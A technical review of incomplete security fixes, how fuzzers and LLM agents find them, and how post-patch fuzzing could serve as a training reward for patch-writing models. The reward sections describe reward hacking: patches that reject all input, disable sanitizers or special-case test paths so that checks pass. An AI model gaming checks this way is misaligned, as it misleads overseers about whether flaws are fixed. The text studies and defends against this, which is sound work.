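Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym*, found incomplete fixes while testing whether agents could trigger old flaws. Their benchmark has 1,507 flaws from 188 OSS-Fuzz projects. An agent receives a description of a flaw and the unpatched code, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The input succeeds if it crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one.

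However, 759 of the agents' inputs crashed the patched program. Wang, Shi and colleagues compared the sanitizer reports with those from the original crash inputs and examined the similar ones by hand. They confirmed 18 incomplete patches (17 in their introduction) in 15 projects. Among the other crashes, they found nine previously unknown flaws that were still in the latest versions.

One incomplete patch was in GDAL, a library for map data. GDAL uses another library to read JPEG images but had not supplied all the error-handling functions that library needs, so a damaged image could make the program call a function that didn't exist. The developers needed three changes to fix this, and after the first, an agent's input still crashed the program at the same place.

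The true share is probably higher than 1.2% (18 of 1,507), because the agents were trying to reproduce the original flaw rather than get past its fix, and they had no patched program to test against. The models also date from 2025, and the best of them reproduced only 22% of the flaws in a sample of 300.

### PatchFuzz: starting where earlier fixes were made

In *PatchFuzz*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) deliberately searched for bugs that fixes had missed or introduced in JavaScript engines, which run JavaScript programs in browsers and other software. They cite Park, Kim and colleagues (2012), who found that 22% to 33% of the fixed bugs they studied had needed more than one attempt.

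A flaw in ChakraCore, the engine of an earlier version of Microsoft's Edge browser, shows why old crash inputs are good starting points. The main part of the crash input is a loop that writes to an array:

```js
for (let i = start; i < end; i++) {
    if (i === 10) {
        /* original  */  i += 0;
        /* one fix   */  for (let j = 0; j < 10; j++) i += 0;
        /* two fixes */  for (let j = 0; j < 0; j++)  i += 0;
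    }
    arr[i] = 1.1;
}
```

Each crash input contained only one of the three marked lines. To save time, the engine's compiler removes the bounds check on `arr[i]` if it can prove that `i` rises steadily and stays inside the array. The compiler simplified `i += 0` to `i = 10` but still treated `i` as an ordinary counter, so its proof was wrong and the program could write outside the array.

The developers corrected this case but overlooked assignments inside another loop, so adding `for (let j = 0; j < 10; j++)` made the crash return. They fixed that too. A loop that never runs then got past the new fix, because the compiler's handling of useless code kept it from reaching the correction. People found these two bypasses, and PatchFuzz automates the search for similar ones:

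1. It looks through a project's history for security fixes, using signs such as keywords and links to security reports. In a test on 600 hand-labelled changes, it found 97% of the security fixes, and 89% of the changes it selected were correct.
2. It collects the crash inputs that developers stored with their fixes, 17,477 in all. It rewrites or removes lines that work only inside the project's own test system.
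3. It records coverage only in functions that a fix changed, and in functions that call them or that they call. The fuzzer therefore keeps inputs that reach new code near earlier fixes and ignores progress elsewhere.
4. It mutates the inputs cautiously. Four times out of five it changes one expression, and otherwise it changes a whole statement, such as a loop.

PatchFuzz found 54 bugs in six engines, including those of Safari, Chrome and Firefox. Twenty-five received CVE entries, and six earned a total of $62,500 in rewards.

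#### How much the old crash inputs helped

Wang, Ma and colleagues then ran PatchFuzz and four other fuzzers for a week on each of 48 engine versions, and repeated this ten times. PatchFuzz found all 54 bugs again. The others found nine, five, two and none, although some could not run on every engine. The comparison favours PatchFuzz because the versions included those in which it had originally found its bugs.

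They also replaced one part of PatchFuzz at a time. With another tool's seeds, which did not cover two of the engines, it found only two of the 34 bugs in the remaining engines. Recording coverage in the whole engine reduced the total from 54 bugs to ten, and using another tool's mutations reduced it to six.

The 54 bugs are not a count of incomplete fixes, because it is hard to establish how a new bug relates to an old crash input, as Wang, Ma and colleagues acknowledge. They trace only one case in detail. Safari's engine had removed an overflow check that was needed when a program took the absolute value of −2,147,483,648. The positive number does not fit in 32 bits, so the result stayed negative, and the program used it as an array index. After the fix, PatchFuzz changed `0xffffffff` to `0xffffffff-1` in the crash input. The engine then miscalculated the range of possible values and removed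 the check again because that range ruled out an overflow. The effect was the same, but the mistake was in a different calculation, so it is debatable whether the fix was incomplete or the engine had a second bug nearby.

### Searching with a fuzzer or an agent

The three searches had different targets, so their totals cannot rank them:

| Search | Target | Bugs found | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
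| OSS-Fuzz | whole projects | tens of thousands since 2016 | free to projects |
| PatchFuzz | code near earlier fixes in six engines | 54, an unknown number from incomplete fixes | none given; one-week runs on an eight-core computer |
| CyberGym's agents | one described flaw at a time | 18 incomplete patches and 9 unknown flaws | about $2 per attempt |

Wang, Shi and colleagues spent more than $40,000 on language models, or about $2,200 per incomplete patch. But this money also paid for comparing 11 models and for a separate search for new flaws. The total excludes the cost of having people examine the crashes.

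In that separate search, agents looked for any flaw in 431 projects that OSS-Fuzz supports, and with GPT-5 they found 22 that nobody had reported. This shows that agents can find bugs that fuzzers have missed, although many of these bugs were probably not very serious. Of the 34 unknown flaws found across all the experiments, 24 were null pointer errors or stack exhaustion, and only one was a write outside a buffer.

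An agent can read the code and work out what an input needs. In the mruby example from PatchBench, it could find the array case that a fuzzer would probably miss. But agents had trouble with long inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 55% of the flaws whose stored crash input was under ten bytes, but only 10% to 15% of those whose input was over 100 bytes. Newer models probably do better. A fuzzer, by contrast, can start from a long, valid file and change small parts of it thousands of times.

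Kilian and Ingram consider continuous scanning with the strongest models too expensive for most projects. Having an agent try once to get past each new fix would be a much smaller job, and the agent could start from the patch and the old crash input. Neither *CyberGym* nor *PatchFuzz* tests this approach directly. Comparing the methods would require giving an agent and a fuzzer the same patched programs and budget.

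### Minutes before merging or months afterwards

An incomplete fix is most dangerous just after the developers merge it. According to Google's *Architecture*, an OSS-Fuzz report becomes public once ClusterFuzz has verified the fix, or after 90 days if that comes sooner. With the narrow patch, the type 1 record may become public a day after the merge, and an attacker only has to change its first byte to get past the patch. Keeping the report private for longer would help only a little, because anyone can read the fix in an open-source project.

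The patch also helps attackers. An agent using GPT-4.1 reproduced 17.1% of flaws, up from 9.4%, when Wang, Shi and colleagues gave it the crash's stack trace, the patch and the patched code. Wang, Ma and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to reuse an old exploit on a flaw that the fix missed.

Suppose one execution in 10 million triggers a surviving crash and the fuzzer runs 1,000 executions a second. By the earlier calculation for short campaigns, five minutes of fuzzing before the merge almost always misses the crash, but twelve hours miss it only about 1% of the time. If the developers merge after five minutes, OSS-Fuzz running on one processor core needs nearly three hours on average to find the crash. An attacker with a hundred cores needs less than two minutes on average. The attacker can also concentrate on the fix, while OSS-Fuzz divides its time across the whole project.

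Twelve hours is a modest delay when a fix already takes a median of two days. The original flaw stays unpatched during that time, but the report is still private. The delay is harder to justify if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, since even a narrow patch would block some attacks.

CIFuzz would ignore the type 2 record because the record also crashes older builds. Developers who want to find it before the merge have to run their own fuzzing campaign from the original crash input.

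## Post-patch fuzzing as a training reward: cost, noise and what it teaches

The same tests could help train the models that write patches. Meta's announcement of AutoPatchBench suggests that the tools around its patch generator could supply a reward during training. The last check those tools run is the replay check, so a developer who wants a stricter reward has to add the benchmark's fuzzing and differential testing.

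### How a test result changes a model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times, and a program gives each attempt a score, called the *reward*. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely and the others less likely. One round of attempts and adjustment is a *step*, and training may take a thousand steps or more.

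Many current methods compare each attempt only with the others at the same task. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Vul-R2*, use such a method to train a model that repairs C and C++ flaws. Leaving out a term that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point, they calculate

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes that kind of attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

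Suppose a model writes eight patches for the record parser. Two have no effect, three are narrow, one is the terminator patch, one refuses every record and one is correct. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the advantages are:

| Patch | Replay check | Variant replay | Post-patch fuzzing | Fuzzing and functional tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect (two) | −1.73 | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.38 |
| Narrow (three) | +0.58 | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.38 |
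| Terminator | +0.58 | +1.29 | −0.58 | −0.38 |
| Refuse all | +0.58 | +1.29 | +1.73 | −0.38 |
| Correct | +0.58 | +1.29 | +1.73 | +2.65 |

Each stricter crash check rewards fewer patches, but always rewards the one that refuses every record. That patch's advantage triples between the replay check and fuzzing, so a reward based only on fuzzing would reinforce that kind of patch more strongly than the replay check does.

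If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This is a good reason to use a stricter check with strong models. Codex passed the replay check on 97% of PatchBench's tasks. If each attempt independently had that chance of passing, about 80% of groups would be all passes. Codex passed all of PatchBench's checks on 59% of tasks, and at that rate fewer than 2% of groups would be all passes. Both shares would be higher in practice because attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together, but the replay check would still waste far more attempts.

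### What published systems reward

Most published systems for training models to repair vulnerabilities never run the patched program. In Vul-R2, a second language model judges whether the patch fixes the flaw. A rejected patch gets −2, and an accepted one gets 1 plus its similarity to the developer's patch, measured from 0 to 1. The answer's format adds or subtracts another point. The model trains first on multiple-choice questions, picking the developer's patch from among wrong ones it wrote itself, and then on writing patches.

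In *SeCuRepair*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distrust language models as judges because they often fail to tell a vulnerable function from its patched version. Their reward averages four scores that measure how closely a patch matches the developer's in text, syntax, data flow and control flow. They chose similarity because large collections of real vulnerabilities lack the build environments and tests needed to run patches.

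Similarity to a correct patch is weak evidence that a small patch is secure. In the record parser, `len >= 16` differs from the correct condition by one character, and the narrow patch only adds `type == 1 &&` to that condition. Both would score highly, and a correct check written differently could score lower than either.

The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) names two more repair systems that reward similarity, PairCode and SecRepair. It recommends similarity rewards where trainers cannot run the code. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) includes repair among its training tasks, and a teacher model provides the reward for repair.

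Team Atlanta's *Teaching LLMs to Retrieve* describes a small Llama model trained to choose which functions and type definitions another model needs to see to write a patch. The idea came from a flaw in the web server Nginx, where adding two missing type definitions to the prompt raised the number of patches that compiled from 5 to 18 out of 20. In training, the Llama model made four rounds of requests, and then GPT-4.1 wrote a patch. The Llama model earned a reward if the patch compiled, kept the program working and fixed the flaw.

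The training used only seven flaws, with groups of 12 attempts. Three successive versions of the model led to sound patches for 9, 11 and 10 of 18 flaws. Team Atlanta gives no figure for the untrained model on those 18, so the benefit of training is unclear. Trail of Bits knew of no other AIxCC finalist that used a fine-tuned model.

None of these rewards involves fuzzing the patched program or replaying a collection of variants, and no published repair system appears to train on either. The estimates of cost and side effects below are therefore illustrations and inferences, except where results from related training are cited.

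### What a thousand steps would cost

If each training step covers 64 flaws with eight attempts at each, it produces 512 patches. PatchBench's two fuzzing stages found medians of 33 and 4 variants per flaw, so this example uses 37 stored inputs per flaw, with an assumed replay time of a tenth of a second each.

| Work on one processor core | Each step | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzz every patch for ten minutes | 85 hours | 85,000 hours |
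| Replay 37 variants on every patch | 0.5 hours | 530 hours |
| Build every patch once, at 16 seconds each | 2.3 hours | 2,300 hours |
| Build every patch once, at 492 seconds each | 70 hours | 70,000 hours |

Collecting the variants for PatchBench's 213 flaws takes a further 71 core-hours, but this only has to be done once. Even including that time, variant replay needs about 140 times less computation than fuzzing.

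The build times are the shortest and longest that Zhang and colleagues report for the AIxCC projects. A build that uses several cores would take more compute than the table shows. Any reward that runs the patched program needs at least one build. Testing with MemorySanitizer as well as AddressSanitizer needs two, which at 492 seconds each would take 140 hours a step, more than the fuzzing itself. Variant replay therefore uses much less compute overall only if the program builds quickly. Recompiling only the files that a patch changes would save much of this time.

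The 85,000 core-hours would be affordable, at about $4,300 if each costs five cents. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used eight graphics processors to train small models to repair ordinary software, and each update took 11.6 minutes after some improvements. A thousand such updates would take about 1,550 graphics-processor hours and cost roughly $6,200 at an assumed $4 an hour. Fuzzing would therefore add a lot to the cost of training a small model, but very little to the cost of training a leading one.

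#### Waiting for the fuzzer

Delay may be a bigger problem than cost. With 512 available cores, the fuzzer can test all the patches at once, but waiting for the results adds ten minutes to every training step, or about a week over 1,000 steps.

Liu and colleagues avoid waiting by training the model on earlier attempts while it generates new ones. Some attempts therefore come from an out-of-date version of the model, and the system discards any that are more than four updates old. Attempts were 2.0 updates old on average. At 11.6 minutes per update, ten minutes of fuzzing would add 0.9 updates to that age. For a slow-building project like Wireshark, two builds of 492 seconds each would add another 1.4, bringing the average to about 4.3, so the system would often discard those attempts. The model would then learn mainly from projects that build quickly, unless the trainer raised the limit.

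### Random errors and errors that favour one kind of patch

Because fuzzing is random, the same patch can earn the full reward once and nothing the next time. If ten minutes of fuzzing misses a patch's surviving crash 55% of the time, two identical copies of that patch in a group will get opposite rewards about half the time. The algorithm then makes the same code both more and less likely in a single step.

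These errors slow training but tend to average out. Over many attempts, the average reward is 0.55 for the flawed patch and 1 for a correct one, so the correct one still becomes more likely.

Failures caused by unrelated bugs can push training steadily in the wrong direction. Suppose `store` has an old bug that a fuzzer triggers within a minute. The correct patch still calls `store` for valid records, so it fails, as do the narrow and terminator patches. Only the patch that refuses every record passes, because it never reaches `store`, and it receives an advantage of 2.65 each time this flaw comes up. Also running each crash input on the reference patch would expose the mistake.

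*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its language model, describes similar errors in a related task. Xiaomi trained the model to write inputs that trigger crashes from flaws found by OSS-Fuzz. CyberGym's test accepts an input if it crashes the vulnerable program but not the fixed one. The test rejects correct inputs if the fix is incomplete, and unrelated changes between the two versions can also reverse the result. Xiaomi rejected the test because it decided that either error would corrupt the training. It also rejected language-model judges, because their verdicts on the same input varied between runs. It chose a fixed rule that compares crash reports.

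Variant replay is similarly repeatable, except for flaws that only sometimes cause a crash. But if no stored variant exposes a particular narrow patch, that patch gets the full reward every time, whereas a fuzzer would sometimes catch it.

Some tests never finish, for example because a build server runs out of memory. *ExecCritic* (2026), which trains agents to repair ordinary software, does not count a missing result as evidence that the patch is wrong. Scoring such attempts as failures would penalise patches for faults in the testing tools.

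### The patches that a crash-only reward favours

A patch that deletes a feature or rejects too much input passes every crash check, as the failures in PatchBench and AIxCC show. Agents in PatchBench wrote checks that were too narrow more often than checks that were too broad. Training on fuzzing results alone would probably reverse this, because fuzzing can lower the reward for a check that is too narrow but never for one that is too broad.

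A fixed time limit would also favour slow code. At 1,000 executions a second, ten minutes of fuzzing has a 99.75% chance of finding a crash that one execution in 100,000 triggers. If a patch slows the program to ten executions a second, the chance falls to 6%. Training could reinforce such patches even if the slowdown were accidental, because they would pass more often. Giving every patch the same number of executions would remove the advantage, but campaigns would take longer and their length would be harder to predict.

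Other patches stop the report without fixing the error. Team Atlanta gives two examples: recompiling C code with hardware memory protection, and wrapping the entry point of a Java program in a handler that catches every exception. A C patch can also turn off AddressSanitizer for a single function with a compiler attribute, or add code that behaves differently when a sanitizer is present. Locking the build settings doesn't prevent either of these last two, so the grader also has to search the patch for them.

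#### Learning the stored inputs

Each training step uses 64 of the 213 flaws, so over 1,000 steps each flaw comes up about 300 times and the model attempts it about 2,400 times. Even if the model never sees the stored variants, they affect its reward, so it gradually learns what a patch has to block. If the variants for the record parser include only types 1 and 2, a patch that checks the length for just those two types gets the same reward as the correct one.

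Models can learn a small set of tasks this thoroughly. Liu and colleagues trained one on the same 160 tasks to test their system, and its reward reached about 96% after 200 passes. High training reward on 213 flaws would therefore be weak evidence that a model could patch other flaws, even if the checks were perfect.

Adding more flaws would help more than fuzzing for longer. Collecting variants for 5,000 flaws, roughly the size of ARVO when Meta used it, would take about 1,700 core-hours, or 2% of the compute needed to fuzz every patch. Each flaw would then come up only 13 times in training. Checking the 5,000 reference patches would take the most effort. Shen and colleagues checked their 213 by hand.

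### Evidence from training on imperfect tests

Liu and colleagues measured some of these effects on ordinary software repairs, where the reward comes from a project's own tests. They audited 17,861 tasks and found that in 5,351 (30%), a plausible but wrong patch earned the full reward. When they strengthened the weak tests, the trained model did better on new tasks, although it appeared to master fewer of the training tasks. Stricter checks on security patches could well have the same effect, so a lower training reward is no reason to abandon them.

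Liu and colleagues also saw a model learn from an oversight in the training system. The model had to call its tools in a set format, but the software repaired many malformed calls before running them, so attempts containing such calls could still earn a reward. One run improved steadily to about 75% and then began to collapse, with malformed output among the symptoms. After the researchers started checking the raw output, training no longer collapsed.

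*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and were in the data used to train the coding agent SWE-agent-LM. A language model compared the patches' behaviour with that of the reference fixes and judged 6.9% of the patches to be wrong. One of these made an exception for the exact path that the test checked. Another detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a prepared table, and another removed an authorisation service's check that the connection was encrypted.

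Those examples show which wrong patches weak tests accept, but not how much rewarding those patches harms the trained model. Rajan cites *When the reward suite is leaky*, an experiment on short Python problems in which the effect on unseen problems was only 0.20 percentage points.

Weak tests may do little harm when the correct solution is also the easiest way to pass. Rajan asked a model to write incorrect patches that would pass the tests, without showing it the reference fix, and 31% of the patches that passed were identical to the reference fix, though the model may have memorised some of them. Security patches are likely to be a worse case, because returning early or deleting the code that crashes is often easier than finding the cause. A reward based only on crashes could therefore do more damage than the Python experiment suggests, though nobody seems to have measured this.

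The damage may also extend beyond patches. Rajan cites research in which models that learned to exploit tests in coding environments later misbehaved more broadly.

### Building a better reward

A trainer can run the cheap checks first and fuzz only the patches that survive them:

1. Apply the patch to a fresh copy of the project, build it and replay the original crash input.
2. Run the functional tests.
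3. Replay the stored variants, and compare the output on harmless inputs with the reference patch's output.
4. Fuzz some of the remaining patches.

If patches passed the stored checks at PatchBench's average rate of 45%, about 232 of the 512 would remain. Fuzzing all of them would take 39 core-hours a step, while fuzzing only the patches for one flaw in ten would take about four. It is better to sample flaws and fuzz all the remaining patches for each than to sample individual patches. If the fuzzer tests only one of two equally narrow patches for the same flaw, the other may keep its full reward, which makes the comparison within that flaw's group of patches misleading.

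The sampled campaigns could be more useful for finding new variants than for computing rewards. When a campaign finds an input that still crashes the patched program, the trainer can add it to the stored collection, as FuzzRepair does. The input must first crash the vulnerable program and run cleanly on the reference patch. Every later patch for that flaw must then prevent the crash. The collection grows where the model's patches are weak, and its results stay repeatable between updates.

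New functional tests need the same precaution. Rajan had a language model write tests to catch patches known to be wrong, and 62% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the reference patch. A reward based on such tests would penalize correct patches.

#### Partial credit

*A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025) notes that rewards in repair tasks are sparse. If all eight attempts at a hard flaw fail, the model learns nothing from them, so it is tempting to reward partial success. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) uses this formula for patches to ordinary software:

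score = share of target tests gained − share of working tests broken + bonus if every target passes and nothing breaks

Suppose a trainer applies this reward to the record parser and counts each variant as a target. If 33 of the 37 variants are type 1 records, the narrow patch stops those 33 and scores 33/37, or 0.89. The patch that refuses every record stops all 37. If only one of 20 functional tests reads a valid record, this patch fails only that test and scores 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Both patches score much higher than one with no effect, so in a group with no correct patch, the model learns to write more patches like these two.

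*ExecCritic* uses a more cautious reward scheme. A patch earns 1.5 if it passes both a selected test and the full evaluation at the first attempt, 1.0 if it needs revision to pass both, and less if it passes only the selected test. A security version could give a small reward for stopping the original crash and most of the reward for passing the full evaluation.

#### Hidden tests and locked settings

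In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, the model never sees the tests that determine its reward, and it cannot tamper with them because the grader applies only the patch to a fresh copy of the project. *ExecCritic* gives no reward to an attempt that edits its tests. For fuzzing, the protected files would have to include the harness, the build scripts and the sanitizer options. Protecting these would occasionally exclude a legitimate repair that needs a new compiler option.

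Rewarding patches that stop hidden variants of the crash input may also teach the model to trace a flaw to its cause or to fuzz its own patch, because both make the patch more likely to stop inputs the model has not seen. A reward based only on a crash input that the model can replay for itself would do little to encourage either habit.

#### Comparing output during training

Adding output comparison is probably more useful than adding more fuzzing, because it can catch many of the wrong patches that never crash, including those that delete features or reject valid input. It needs a reference patch, but this is much less of a problem in training than in practice, because the trainer can use old flaws that developers have already fixed.

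PatchBench's checks still accept some wrong patches. In the review by Shen and colleagues, about 7% of the Codex patches that passed were wrong. Training on these checks would probably increase that share, because rewarding a wrong patch makes the model more likely to write similar ones. The reward would not reveal the increase, so detecting it requires a test that isn't part of the reward, such as long fuzzing campaigns and human review of patches for projects that the model has not trained on.
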